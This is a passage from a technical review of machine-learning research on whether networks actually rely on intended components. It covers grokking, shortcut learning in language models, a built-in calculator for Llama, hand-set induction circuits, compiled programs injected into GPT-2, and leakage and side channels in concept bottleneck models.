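Reliance can also shift while performance stays the same. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7, using 30% of all possible pairs. Accuracy on those pairs quickly reached 100%, but accuracy on the rest stayed low until around epoch 10,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), when it rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation *grokking*. At first the network memorised the answers. By Geirhos and colleagues' definition, memorisation is overfitting and not a shortcut, because it fails even on new examples from the same source.

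By the end, the network had learned a general method. It represented each number as an angle and used trigonometric identities to compute, for every possible answer c,

cos(w(a + b − c))

at five values of the frequency w. All five cosines reach their maximum together only at the correct answer. Nanda and colleagues could therefore split the network's output into a part at these five frequencies, which comes from the general method, and a remainder, which contains most of what it memorised. They measured two losses:

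- *Restricted loss* keeps only the part at the five frequencies. It falls as the general method becomes able to produce the answers without help.
- *Excluded loss* removes that part and measures the error on the training pairs. It stays low as long as memorisation is enough for those pairs, and rises as the network comes to depend on the general method.

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
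|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Flat | Flat | Rises | Starts to fall |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Levels off | Keeps falling |

In the middle phase, the network was already moving from memorised answers to computed ones, though neither training loss nor test loss showed it. Test loss dropped only when weight decay removed the leftover memorisation. Without weight decay or some other regularisation, the network never generalised. This fits the two-weight model, in which decay makes the output depend more on whichever solution needs the smallest weights. With enough training data, test loss fell together with training loss instead of later.

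*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) found the same pattern in networks that learned to combine elements of mathematical groups. Grokking also occurred when those networks were trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, instead of weight decay. Barez and colleagues point out that researchers usually derive such measures by working out what the finished network does, then going back to earlier checkpoints. Designers who supply the routine know the correct computation from the start, so they could track the network's reliance on it throughout training.

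### Competing strategies that share parts

Singh and colleagues studied a small transformer that shifted during training from copying a label out of its input to recalling it from its weights. They tracked the change with a behavioural version of the swap test, exchanging the labels of the two example images so that copying would give one answer and recall the other. At first the model nearly always gave the copying answer, then the two strategies were about equally strong, and finally recall was stronger. Both strategies were present from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences.

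Singh and colleagues mixed weights from different points in training to show that the two strategies shared the second layer and competed over the first. Once the second layer had formed, replacing it with the version from the end of training made almost no difference. But when they held the first layer at an earlier stage, the network kept the strategy it had used at that stage. The first layer's attention had shifted during training from the preceding token to the current one, which changed the second layer's input. Examining only the second layer would not have revealed the change in strategy, because that layer performed the same operation throughout.

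They also measured how the final strategy depended on the first layer. Removing the first layer's direct contribution to the output lowered accuracy only from 98.7% to 98.5%. Removing its contribution to the content that the second layer copied lowered accuracy to 59.3%, where guessing would give 50%. A component can therefore look unimportant if researchers remove only one of the paths through which it affects the output.

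They came closer to supplying a working component when they transplanted the second layer of a recall network into a network learning to copy. When the original network had trained only on recall, the transplanted layer helped only if it was taken between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into that training. Layers taken later had probably become too specialised for recall.

### Pretrained language models

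A large pretrained model starts with many useful features, so the correct one may be as available as the shortcut. Recent studies give mixed results on whether such models rely on shortcuts. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) fine-tuned a model on multiple-choice questions for which the correct answer was option C 75% of the time. The model used Coconut, a method that does intermediate reasoning in hidden vectors instead of text. The share of its wrong answers that were C rose from about 30% to about 70%. Overall accuracy fell only slightly, which suggests that the model still used the content of most questions it could answer and chose C when unsure.

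*Belief-Sim* (2026) found much less reliance on shortcuts in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models fine-tuned to simulate how susceptible people are to misinformation. When the researchers removed or altered a shortcut cue, few predictions changed. In the worst case they discuss, a fully fine-tuned Qwen model changed 11% of its predictions. The figure was zero when they trained only Qwen's output layer, which left its pretrained features unchanged.

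Evidence from standard benchmarks is harder to interpret. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) tested eight language models on whether one sentence follows from another, after removing all the nouns or shuffling the words. All but one, a model that reasons before answering, stayed fairly accurate on these damaged inputs. Results on 368 new test items suggested that this accuracy came from shortcuts in the benchmarks rather than memorised answers. But accuracy without the nouns shows only that a shortcut is sufficient. A model might still rely on the full meaning when the sentence is intact, and Talman and Chatzikyriakidis conclude that the result is more informative about the benchmarks than about the models.

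Language models can also contain correct information that their answers do not reflect. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) used a second model to rewrite each input with a different value of the shortcut, then took a weighted average of the first model's predictions. This performed nearly as well as fine-tuning on balanced data, without changing any model weights.

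Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found unused information even without a planted shortcut. They asked Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered yes every time. A linear probe on its activations, tested on logical structures it had not seen, scored a valid conclusion higher than an invalid one in 96% of comparisons. The model's own score for "yes" always exceeded its score for "no", but the margin was larger for the valid conclusion in 89% of comparisons. Shifting the cutoff by one fitted number raised accuracy from 50% to 81%, so the information had reached the output but the model's threshold for answering yes was wrong.

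A poor threshold may also explain part of the gap reported in *Interpretability without actionability* (2026). Qwen 2.5 7B detected only 45.1% of hazards in medical cases, while a probe on its activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with a score of 98.2%. The paper subtracts one figure from the other, which is misleading because the probe's score measures how well it ranks cases, not the share of hazards it detects. But interventions on the model's internals did not correct its errors, so a poor threshold probably isn't the whole explanation.

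Shortcuts can also affect whether models use their own intermediate steps. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) trained models on arithmetic problems of the form (a ± b) × c, modulo 38, with the intermediate result written out. Some values of c make the problem easier. If c is 0, for example, the answer is 0 whatever the bracket contains. Throughout training, the models skipped the intermediate step more often on these easier problems.

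*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) planted a signal that always agreed with the answer in training, then removed that correlation. Models that wrote all their reasoning into one long text usually followed the signal, even when the signal was only whether the answer fell at an odd or even position. A recursive model could see only the part of the problem it was working on, so it never had access to the signal and remained accurate. The calculator that Dietz and Klakow added to Llama lacks this protection because later layers can still read the question's digits.

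## Experiments that build a correct routine into the network

Installing a routine that already works removes the disadvantage the correct feature had in the shortcut experiments, but training may not connect the rest of the network to it. Few researchers have installed such a routine, and fewer have removed it afterwards or swapped its output. The experiments differ mainly in whether training can alter the routine and whether the network has another way to reach the answer.

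### A calculator inside Llama

The calculator that Dietz and Klakow inserted after layer 1 of Llama 3.1 8B is a frozen routine in the strictest sense, since its arithmetic is ordinary code. Their module has 17 million trainable numbers, about 0.2% of Llama's total, all of them in the parts that connect the calculator to Llama. It works in three stages:

1. *Input mapping.* When the user's message ends, an attention mechanism searches it for the tokens that contain the problem. It outputs a probability for every possible digit at each position of the two numbers, and for each of the four operations.
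2. *Calculation.* The calculator takes the most probable digits and operation and computes the exact result.
3. *Output mapping.* Trained, gated connections turn the resulting digits into changes to Llama's activations at each later token.

The auxiliary loss trains the input mapping on labelled problems, while the ordinary loss on Llama's answer trains the output mapping. During training, Dietz and Klakow replaced the calculator's result with the correct one so the output mapping could start learning before the input mapping was accurate. The routine therefore supplied exact answers from the first training step, which in the two-route model leaves little for a competing route to learn.

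The format of the digits mattered a great deal. Llama splits numbers from the left into groups of up to three digits, so 12345678 becomes 123, 456 and 78. The module worked well when it also lined up numbers from the left, but when it lined them up from the right, as people do on paper, it often failed to converge or did no better than ordinary fine-tuning. The arithmetic was exact in both versions, so an exact routine can be nearly useless if its inputs and outputs do not fit the way the network represents numbers.

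Dietz and Klakow tested the finished model on BIG-bench Arithmetic, a benchmark of problems with numbers up to five digits long. For comparison, they trained an adapter (a small add-on network) of the same size on the same data but without the calculator.

| Task | Llama with adapter | Llama with calculator |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 95% | 99% |
| Subtraction | 88% | 99% |
| Multiplication | 22% | 99% |
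| Division | 75% | 98% |
| Overall | 70% | 99% |

The multiplication scores are fairly good evidence that the model relies on the calculator. If the adapter's 22% is roughly what Llama can manage by itself, most of the correct products from the model with the calculator must have come from the calculator. The addition scores are weaker evidence, because Llama could do nearly all of the addition without help. The model may well depend on the calculator for multiplication but use the calculator and its own method in parallel for addition.

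### The calculator with a second path beside it

Dietz and Klakow then opened a way around the calculator. In this hybrid, the input mapping sends an extra output straight to the output mapping, and the ordinary loss can train the whole path. They call it a shortcut, but it is only a connection and could in principle carry a correct computation. They compared three versions of the module:

| Module | Accuracy on the benchmark |
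|---|---|
| Calculator only | Converges within 70 epochs and stays stable |
| Calculator and direct connection | Varies widely, and ends lower overall |
| Direct connection only | Rises while the model learns the answer format, then stops at the adapter's level |

Adding a direct connection that the model didn't need therefore made it worse. Dietz and Klakow suggest that this connection learned faster than the calculator's connections, generalised badly, and then interfered with the calculator's contribution. This is plausible because they trained on only 10,000 problems, and a direct connection that memorises the answers leaves almost no training error for the calculator to remove.

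Their explanation is more complicated if they also replaced the calculator's result with the correct one when training the hybrids. The output mapping would then have had exact digits from the start and needed only to learn to read them, so the direct connection would have interfered with a competing route that already supplied every correct answer.

Other causes could produce the same drop in accuracy. The hybrid may have relied on the calculator throughout, while the direct connection only added noise. Or the input mapping, which now served both paths, may have become worse at picking out the numbers, so that the calculator solved the wrong problem. Disabling each path in turn, running a swap test, or checking the numbers that reached the calculator would help to separate these cases. Dietz and Klakow report neither these measurements nor the gate values, although they point out that the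 gates make the calculator's influence measurable. Their ablation shows that an open bypass can harm a model with a perfect routine, but not how much the harmed model still used that routine.

They also blame Llama's original training, in which the model had to learn to guess plausible answers to sums it could not work out. Adding the calculator during pretraining, which they have not tested, might prevent the model from learning to guess. It would also let the rest of the model learn to present numbers in a form the input mapping can read, which a frozen Llama cannot do.

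### Freezing the routine, or letting it change

A calculator written in code can't change during training, but gradients can't pass through it. Hadash, Kermany and colleagues (2018), in *Estimate and Replace*, got around this by training with a neural network that imitates the exact function, then replacing that network with the real function after training. This let them compare a frozen imitation with a trainable one on the same task.

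Each question was about a table, for example "Which countries won more than 7 gold medals?" To answer, the network had to choose one of five functions (such as greater-than or maximum), a column of the table and a number from the question. A separate stand-in imitated each function and marked the rows that satisfied the condition. Hadash and colleagues gave the network no labels for these choices, so it had to learn them from the final answers.

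In the version that worked best, they trained the stand-ins beforehand and then added two terms to the loss:

L = L_task + λ₁L_soft + λ₂L_hard

L_task is the error on the final answer. L_soft and L_hard compare the stand-in's output with what the real function returns for the network's current choices. L_soft does this when the network passes on a weighted blend of options, and L_hard when it passes on a single option. These two terms, weighted by λ₁ and λ₂, adjust only the stand-in, to keep it close to the real function while L_task trains the whole network.

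The table gives average accuracy over ten runs. Even a good stand-in did poorly on the test questions because they used larger numbers than the training questions.

| Stand-in | Training questions | Test questions, stand-in in place | Test questions, real function in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never trained to imitate the function | 90% | 11% | 8% |
| Trained beforehand, then frozen | 9% | 2% | 17% |
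| Trained beforehand, then left trainable | 97% | 22% | 33% |
| Held to its job by the extra terms only | 76% | 22% | 69% |
| Trained beforehand and held to its job | 98% | 47% | 98% |

The last column tests whether the real function can replace the stand-in. If the network still calls the function as intended, the replacement should work. With the trainable stand-in, it worked for only a third of the questions, even though the network had learned its training questions almost perfectly. Training had changed the routine, the way the network called it, or both. Training accuracy alone did not reveal this, because it was almost the same when the extra terms kept the stand-in doing its intended job.

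Freezing the stand-in prevented the drift but left the network unable to learn even the training questions. Hadash and colleagues suggest that the fixed stand-in stopped the rest of the network from fitting the data. Early in training, the network sends the stand-in blends of columns and numbers, and a stand-in trained on clean inputs may give misleading gradients for these. Dietz and Klakow avoided the problem by using labels to train the input mapping directly on what to send. Training with a frozen routine seems to require some help of this kind, because the routine is useless until the network learns how to call it.

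When the network did learn to call the real function, it needed much less data. On a simpler task of comparing two numbers, a network trained on 250 questions reached 97% accuracy with the real function, while one trained without the extra terms reached 53%.

### Holding steps of a circuit correct throughout training

Designers can also supply part of a mechanism that the network would otherwise learn by itself. Singh and colleagues did this in their 2024 experiments on induction heads. An attention block contains several heads, each of which determines which earlier tokens to read and what to copy from them. Given the sequence A 0 B 1 A, an induction head finds the earlier A and copies the 0 that followed it. In the experiments, A and B are images of handwritten characters, and 0 and 1 are labels that change at random from one sequence to the next, so memorising them doesn't help and the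 network has to copy.

Their transformer has two layers with eight heads each. Copying the right label takes five steps:

1. A head in the first layer attends from each token to the one before it, for instance from 0 to A.
2. It copies that token's content forward, so the position of 0 now also records that A came before it.
3. A head in the second layer reads what it needs from the residual stream: a query (what to look for), keys (what each position offers as a match) and values (what to copy).
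4. It matches the final A to the position that records a preceding A.
5. It copies the label at that position to the output.

When trained normally, the network chooses between the two labels at random for a long time, then learns abruptly. Singh and colleagues clamped some steps of its computation, holding them at their correct values from the start of training, and watched how the network learned the rest.

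| Steps held correct | How the network learned the rest |
|---|---|
| None | Long plateau, then a drop in the loss lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| 1 | Much the same |
| 1 and 2 | A sharper drop, lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| 5 and the value part of 3 (copying) | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 iterations |
| 1, 2, 4 and the query and key parts of 3 (matching) | Smooth improvement with no plateau |

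The figure of 75,000 may make the result look slightly better than it is. Clamping steps 1 and 2 required keeping the first layer's output separate from the original input, which made that output easier for the second layer to read.

They explain the speed-up with a model in which the output is a product of three learned parts, a, b and c. A one-number version with a target of 1 has the loss

L = ½(1 − abc)²

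As with the stacked weights in the two-route model, each part learns slowly while the others are still small. If all three start at 0.01, the output takes about 99 units of training time to reach half its target. It takes about 4.6 units with c held at 1, and about 0.7 with both b and c held at 1. Supplying one correct part can therefore help whatever depends on it learn much faster. Clamping only step 1 helped so little because several unlearned parts still had to develop together.

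#### When the supplied head is wrong

In a further experiment, Singh and colleagues clamped only the attention pattern of one second-layer head and left the other seven heads free to learn. They varied the clamped head's strength, which is its attention to the correct label minus its attention to the wrong one. At a strength of 1, the head attended only to the correct label, and the network learned quickly and smoothly. Learning slowed as the strength fell. At 0, the head attended equally to both labels, and the network did not use it but learned to match with the other heads.

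At −1, the head always attended to the wrong label, but learning was smooth again. The network copied both labels and then subtracted the one the clamped head had found. This works because, with only two candidates, knowing the wrong label is enough to identify the right one. So a network can depend heavily on a frozen component while using its output in an unintended way. Removing the component would reveal the dependence, but only a swap test or examining the later steps would reveal the subtraction.

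The learning curves don't show whether the seven free heads also learned to match when the clamped head was perfect. They might have, because networks without clamping developed far more induction heads than they needed. In these networks, all eight second-layer heads became induction heads to some degree. Removing any one of the seven weaker heads had almost no effect. Accuracy was still about 98% after removing the strongest head, or after removing all the heads except the strongest.

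Singh and colleagues disabled all but one second-layer attention head from the start of training. Whichever head they kept, the network still learned the task almost perfectly, but more slowly. They conclude that the spare capacity lets networks learn faster. Since training can produce several copies of a mechanism when one would be enough, a designer who supplies one can't assume that the network won't learn others.

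#### Clamped outputs and frozen weights

Besides clamping, which sets activations directly, Singh and colleagues tried freezing the first layer's weights, taken from a network that had already learned the task, while a new second layer trained on top. The new layer learned much faster when the frozen weights came from a network with the same random starting weights as its own. Weights from other networks also performed steps 1 and 2, but probably represented the results in directions that the new layer was less ready to use. The right-aligned calculator may have failed for a similar reason.

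### An induction circuit that training is free to change

*The Transformer Cookbook* includes induction heads among its examples of hand-set weights. Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Reset*, tested what happens to a hand-built induction circuit in training. They wrote it into a language model with 127 million weights, left the other weights random, and then trained everything on English text. The circuit has four parts:

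- Three heads in the lowest layer copy each token's own content into the residual stream.
- That layer's MLP writes the same constant vector at every position. This gives later heads something to attend to that depends only on position.
- Two heads use the constant to attend one token back and pass that token's content forward.
- Four induction heads in later layers match the current token against this content and copy what followed.

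On repeated random tokens, the four induction heads already put 74–81% of their attention on the right token before any training. After training on 30 million words, the model had a perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, of 70.5, against 88.4 for a model that started with random weights. Another model had first trained on 100 million words of different English text, then received a new vocabulary with fresh input and output weights. It reached 70.9, so the circuit alone lowered perplexity about as much as the earlier training did. The pretrained model's induction heads also ended up where Fittschen and colleagues had placed the built-in ones.

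A useful circuit can therefore stay in place without being frozen. There was no obvious pressure to remove this one during training, because language models form induction heads on their own. The stand-ins that drifted in Hadash and colleagues' experiments were different, because the network could have divided up the work in many other ways and answered the training questions equally well.

Fittschen and colleagues also provide some evidence that a network does not build a second circuit beside an inherited one. They trained the same random model three times with different data order, vocabulary and input weights. An average of four heads per run passed their threshold for an induction head, and no head passed in more than one run, so twelve different heads passed in total. They did the same with the model that had learned its circuit from English. Only four different heads passed across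 the three runs, and three of them passed in every run. If these models had each built a fresh set of induction heads, the number of different heads should have been much higher. Weaker heads below the threshold could still provide some backup.

To see which parts mattered, they copied components of the English-trained model into one with random weights. Copying the lowest layer and the six heads together gave 79% of the head start. Copying the six heads alone gave only 15%, because the heads that attend one token back depend on the constant that the lowest layer supplies. Giving those same components new random weights in the English-trained model left 6% of the head start.

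They made these changes before the main training, however, and did not remove the circuit from a finished model. The results therefore show how much the circuit helps as a starting point, but not how much the finished model relies on it. The benefit also shrinks over time. English pretraining lowered perplexity by 45% after 10 million words of further training but by only about 1% after 300 million, because the random model had by then learned its own induction heads. A model can still depend fully on its original circuit after this advantage has faded. They tested the hand-built version only at 30 million words.

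### Heads learned from an artificial language

In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) tested the finished model more directly by removing attention heads after training. They first trained a language model with 160 million weights on strings of brackets, rather than writing a circuit by hand. Every bracket had to close, but different kinds could cross, as in ([)]. They then found the half of the heads that mattered most for predicting brackets, and trained the whole model on English text.

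At the end, they kept only those heads and replaced the output of each of the others with its average. The model was better at predicting English and judging grammar than it was with a random half of the heads or with the half that mattered less for brackets. It still did worse than the full model, so the other heads had become useful too. The bracket-trained heads evidently remained important, but the test doesn't show that they kept the same function, because a head that once matched brackets could be doing something else that helps with English.

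The benefit of such training is less settled. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, a model with a billion weights needed 33% fewer training tokens to reach its usual performance on English if it was first trained on brackets. Fittschen and colleagues cite a 2026 replication by Riazhskykh and colleagues in which the gains did not hold consistently across model sizes, vocabularies and languages. In Fittschen and colleagues' own experiments, training on brackets produced no induction heads. It helped less than English did early on but slightly more after 300 million words, and they did not identify why.

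Copying a whole trained network into a larger one is a looser way to supply a routine. In an informal experiment, the experimenter did this for Domineering, a board game in which one player places dominoes vertically and the other horizontally. A small network first learned to play and to report, for each of 16 regions of the board, how many more vertical moves than horizontal ones were available. The experimenter copied this network into the first three layers of a larger one, where the new components in those layers initially contributed nothing. The experimenter then trained the larger network on the game alone, with every weight free to change.

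By the end, a probe on the third layer explained about 33% of the variation in these regional counts, compared with 28% in large networks that had started from random weights. The gap was still shrinking, and different ways of extrapolating the curve gave different answers about whether the gap would close. The small network had learned the counts explicitly, so most of that information had become harder to read. The large network may never have needed the information in that form, and a probe cannot show whether the network used what remained.

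### Making a language model follow a compiled program

Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025), in *Tracr-Injection*, tried to transfer exact algorithms into a language model that had already been through pretraining, GPT-2-large. They wrote three programs in RASP, a language whose instructions correspond to transformer operations, and compiled each into a small transformer. The programs check whether brackets balance, count how often the letter x appears, and add two numbers. Three losses then guided the fine-tuning of GPT-2:

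- an ordinary loss on the answers;
- a loss that compares the compiled model's residual stream, layer by layer, with a linear readout of GPT-2's;
- a loss that keeps GPT-2's predictions on ordinary text close to the original ones.

The comparison with the compiled model only ensures that the program's variables are present in GPT-2. To make GPT-2 use them, Vergara-Browne and Soto intervened during training at the last layer they compared. They replaced its residual stream h with

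h′ = h_proj + roll(h − h_proj)

Here h_proj is the part of the stream accessible to the readout, and "roll" takes the rest from a different example in the batch. Any information in GPT-2 that bypasses the program's variables at this layer is therefore about the wrong problem. This blocks the kind of path that Dietz and Klakow opened in their hybrid, but only at one layer.

They then tested whether GPT-2 relied on the program's answer in the bracket task by adding noise to the stream at that layer. Noise in the directions that encode the answer reduced accuracy more than equally strong noise in random directions, so later layers evidently read the answer from the stream. This test can't show whether GPT-2's earlier layers worked out the answer by some other method.

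Unfamiliar inputs are a better test of whether GPT-2 follows the program. The comparison model had ordinary fine-tuning, without the compiled model or the intervention.

| Test | Can the compiled program do it? | GPT-2 with the injected program | GPT-2 with ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums that carry through every digit, such as 299 + 1 | Yes | 47.8% | 49.1% |
| Counting when every letter is x | Yes | 21.9% | 33.3% |
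| Brackets with the last one missing | Yes | 96.6% | 75.3% |
| Bracket strings three times as long | No | 98.5% | 88.6% |
| Strings with a new kind of bracket | No | 99.1% | 84.3% |

A model that ran the programs would get the first three tests completely right and should fail the last two. GPT-2 failed most of the counting tests and about half of the sums, although it scored 95% or more on ordinary examples of both tasks. It also did well on bracket strings that the program cannot handle. Supplying the program's variables clearly improved what GPT-2 learned about brackets, but the model learned its own procedure. Vergara-Browne and Soto ran each experiment only once, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

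### Program executors and compiled libraries

More ambitious designs build a whole computer into the network. According to Percepta's *Field Notes*, the company announced in March 2026 that it had built a computer inside a transformer, and that it can run arbitrary C programs for millions of steps. This shows what a transformer can compute. Whether a model relies on such a computer becomes a question only when the model also has another way to reach an answer, and no published test of that situation is known.

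The same is true of *Algorithmic Language Models with Neurally Compiled Libraries* (2024), which adds a library of algorithms to Llama 3.2. All of Llama's layers except the last process the question and produce a vector, which the system uses to choose a library function and its inputs. In training, the system runs every function and weights each result by the probability it gives that function. The gradient can therefore pass through the choice, and the model may be able to learn which function to call from correct answers alone, whereas Dietz and Klakow needed labels for that choice.

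The added final layer computes its answer from the library's output, so the library is harder to bypass than a calculator that writes into the residual stream. But Llama could still compute a sum in its own layers and then use the library only to add zero to the result. Removal and swap tests would miss this bypass, as they would miss modules that only pass their inputs along. Comparing the function and inputs the model selected with those in the question would reveal it.

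## Experiments that supervise an intermediate step: concept bottlenecks

Designers cannot always write the routine they want a network to use. For example, nobody has exact code for spotting a black wing in a photograph, but people can easily label the photographs that show one, and the network can learn the step from those labels. Llama's calculator worked from the start of training, but a learned step becomes accurate gradually, while the rest of the network is already learning to predict the answer.

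The best-known design of this kind is the concept bottleneck. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, took ordinary image networks, resized one layer to have one unit per human-labelled concept, and added a loss that trains each unit to match its concept. The network then computes f(g(x)), where g turns the image x into concept values and f turns those values into the answer. Because f receives nothing else, the image can affect the answer only through the concept layer, whereas a residual stream can carry other information about the input past a supervised step.

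### Independent, sequential and joint training

Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train the two parts:

- *Independent* training fits g to the concept labels and, separately, fits f to predict the answer from the true labels. In the finished model, f receives g's predictions instead.
- *Sequential* training fits g first, then fits f to g's predictions.
- *Joint* training fits both at once, with the loss L = L_answer + λL_concepts. Errors in the answer therefore also change how the network computes the concepts.

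Joint training makes no use of the concept labels and produces an ordinary network when λ is very small, and it approaches sequential training when λ is very large.

They tried all three on two tasks. One was to grade knee arthritis from X-rays on a scale from 0 to 3, using ten clinical concepts such as bone spurs. The other was to identify 200 bird species from photographs, using 112 attributes such as wing colour. For comparison, they trained an ordinary network and a multitask network, which predicts the concepts as an extra output.

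| Model | Arthritis grade, root mean square error | Bird species, error | Bird concepts, error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 9.3% (read by a probe) |
| Multitask network | 0.425 | 16.2% | not given |

Supervising an intermediate step does not by itself make the output depend on that step. The multitask network was the best at naming birds, but it doesn't use its concept predictions to compute its answer, so changing them cannot change the answer.

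To test whether f used the concepts as intended, Koh and colleagues replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones. In this swap test, the new values are known to be correct, so the answer should improve. On the X-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, the independent model did best, because its f had been trained on the true concepts.

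Joint models were less reliable. An X-ray model trained with λ = 0.01 instead of 1 performed slightly worse when it was given the true concepts. Its answer still depended entirely on the concept layer, but the layer no longer held the concepts in the form the labels prescribed, so the layer's function had changed in the sense used for the calculator.

The joint model for birds was the most accurate bottleneck, and corrections did not improve its answers either. This may be partly because the model passed unbounded scores to f, so the experimenters had to choose which number should stand for "true". When they limited the scores to between 0 and 1, corrections worked better, but the error without corrections rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

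A bottleneck network can still learn shortcuts for recognising the concepts themselves. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background, then changed the pairings for the test images. The ordinary network got 62.7% of the test images wrong, and the three bottleneck models got between 48% and 50% wrong. The bottleneck probably helped because several species share each concept, so each concept appeared with several backgrounds during training. But the bottleneck models made about twice as many concept errors as they did on normal photographs. Some of the concept units had probably learned to use the background, although birds in strange places may also be harder to recognise.

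### Leakage: concept values that carry the answer

A human label for "black wings" is yes or no, while the network's value for it is usually a number with many possible settings. Those settings leave room for extra information. Suppose there are four equally common species, and a jointly trained network gives these values:

| Species | True label for black wings | Network's value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.97 |
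| B | 1 | 0.88 |
| C | 0 | 0.12 |
| D | 0 | 0.03 |

Every value is correct when rounded to the nearest whole number, so the concept accuracy is perfect. The true label only narrows four species down to two, which is one bit of information, while the network's exact value identifies the species, which is two bits. If f has learned to distinguish 0.97 from 0.88, it no longer needs the other concepts.

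Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines this kind of leakage by the inequality

I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)

Here Cᵢ is the true label of concept i, Ĉᵢ is the network's representation of it, and Y is the answer. I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. The representation of one concept can also leak information about a different concept, in which case I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) exceeds I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ). Researchers usually have to estimate mutual information or use indirect tests, because the representations are continuous and some models use a long vector for each concept.

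Leakage is a bypass through the supplied step, in which the concept units carry extra information about the image that the network uses to predict the answer. Ablating the whole concept layer would therefore make the network fail and suggest that it depends on the concepts, even if it relies on the extra information. Joint training encourages leakage because the gradient from the answer reaches the concept units. Leakage can also occur with separate training, since a continuous concept prediction may contain more information about the image than a yes or no.

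*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, November 2026) reports a direct test. The concept labels are shuffled among the training images, so a photograph of a bus may get the labels for a tulip, but each image keeps its correct answer. The labels keep their overall frequencies and combinations but no longer give any information about the image. A model that can answer only through the meaning of its concepts should then do no better than guessing.

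Park ran the test on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with 892 concepts. The concept labels came from CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image. Three of the designs give the clearest comparison:

| Design | What the answer layer receives | Accuracy, true concept labels | After correcting 50 concepts | Accuracy, shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard bottleneck | Yes or no for each concept | 62.0% | 64.0% | 1.0% |
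| Latent-class bottleneck | Yes or no, with links between concepts | 65.5% | 67.5% | 1.0% |
| Label-free bottleneck | Continuous values | 64.8% | 61.2% | 65.3% |

Guessing would give 1%. The label-free design did as well with meaningless concepts as with real ones. Its concept layer computes 892 numbers from the features of a pretrained image model, and even arbitrarily chosen numbers of this kind can preserve most of the features' information about the class. A fourth design, which links the concepts through a Gaussian distribution, leaked slightly and reached 5.0%.

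For this test, Park had to switch off a filter in the label-free design that would have discarded every badly learned concept. The test also retrains the model, so it shows that the layer can carry the answer without the concepts, but not that the normally trained model uses the layer this way. The corrections are better evidence of what the normally trained model does, because they are made to that model. They made the label-free model less accurate. However, each correction in that model sets a continuous unit to a chosen number, and some of the lost accuracy may come from unusual combinations of numbers.

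Passing only yes or no to the answer layer removes most of the room for leakage but often lowers accuracy somewhat. The latent-class design avoided that loss here by learning which concepts tend to occur together. In birds, for instance, a black crown usually comes with a black throat, so correcting one concept can update the other. However, when Park kept only 10% of the concept labels, the label-free design was more accurate before any corrections (63.4% against 60.9%).

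### Side channels: an open path past the concepts

Leakage requires a concept value that can carry more information than its label. A side channel is a separate path that carries unlabelled information from the image directly to the final step. Designers usually add one on purpose, because the labelled concepts rarely contain everything the answer depends on. Koh and colleagues warned that side channels make corrections less reliable. If someone corrects the wing colour, the side channel may still pass on the network's own wrong estimate of that colour.

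Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, showed that many such designs have the same structure. One part computes the concepts c from the input x, another computes the side channel z from x, and a final step predicts the answer y from both:

p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x) · p(z | x) · p(y | c, z)

The sum runs over all possible values of c and z. In some designs, z is a vector of unlabelled numbers. In others, it selects or generates a logical rule, which the final step applies to the concepts. A rule looks easier to interpret than unlabelled numbers, but it can also bypass the concepts. If five concepts are all true and the answer is yes, the side channel could supply a rule that requires all five, one that requires only the first, or one that gives yes regardless of the concepts.

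#### The Sidechannel Independence Score

To measure how much a model uses its side channel, Debot and Marra cut the channel off from the input. They replace p(z | x) with a distribution p(z) that is the same for every input, so that the final step still receives a value for z but learns nothing about the image from it. The *Sidechannel Independence Score* (SIS) is the share of inputs for which the predicted answer stays the same:

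SIS = (1/N) Σ 1[yₓ = ȳₓ]

Here yₓ is the normal prediction for input x, ȳₓ is the prediction with the channel cut off, and 1[…] is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. If 600 of 1,000 test images keep their prediction, the score is 60%. Because the score comes from a sample, it is uncertain, and Debot and Marra use Hoeffding's inequality to bound the chance of an error of ε or more by 2exp(−2Nε²), where N is the number of images. At 95% confidence, 1,000 images give a margin of about 4.3 percentage points either way, and a margin of 2 points would take about 4,600 images.

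The score is an ablation measure, so it has the weaknesses of other ablations. On a yes-or-no question with evenly split answers, two unrelated predictions agree half the time, so a score of 50% can mean that the concepts alone are no help in predicting the full model's output. A high score shows that the side channel is unnecessary for most predictions, though the full model could still use it as a parallel route.

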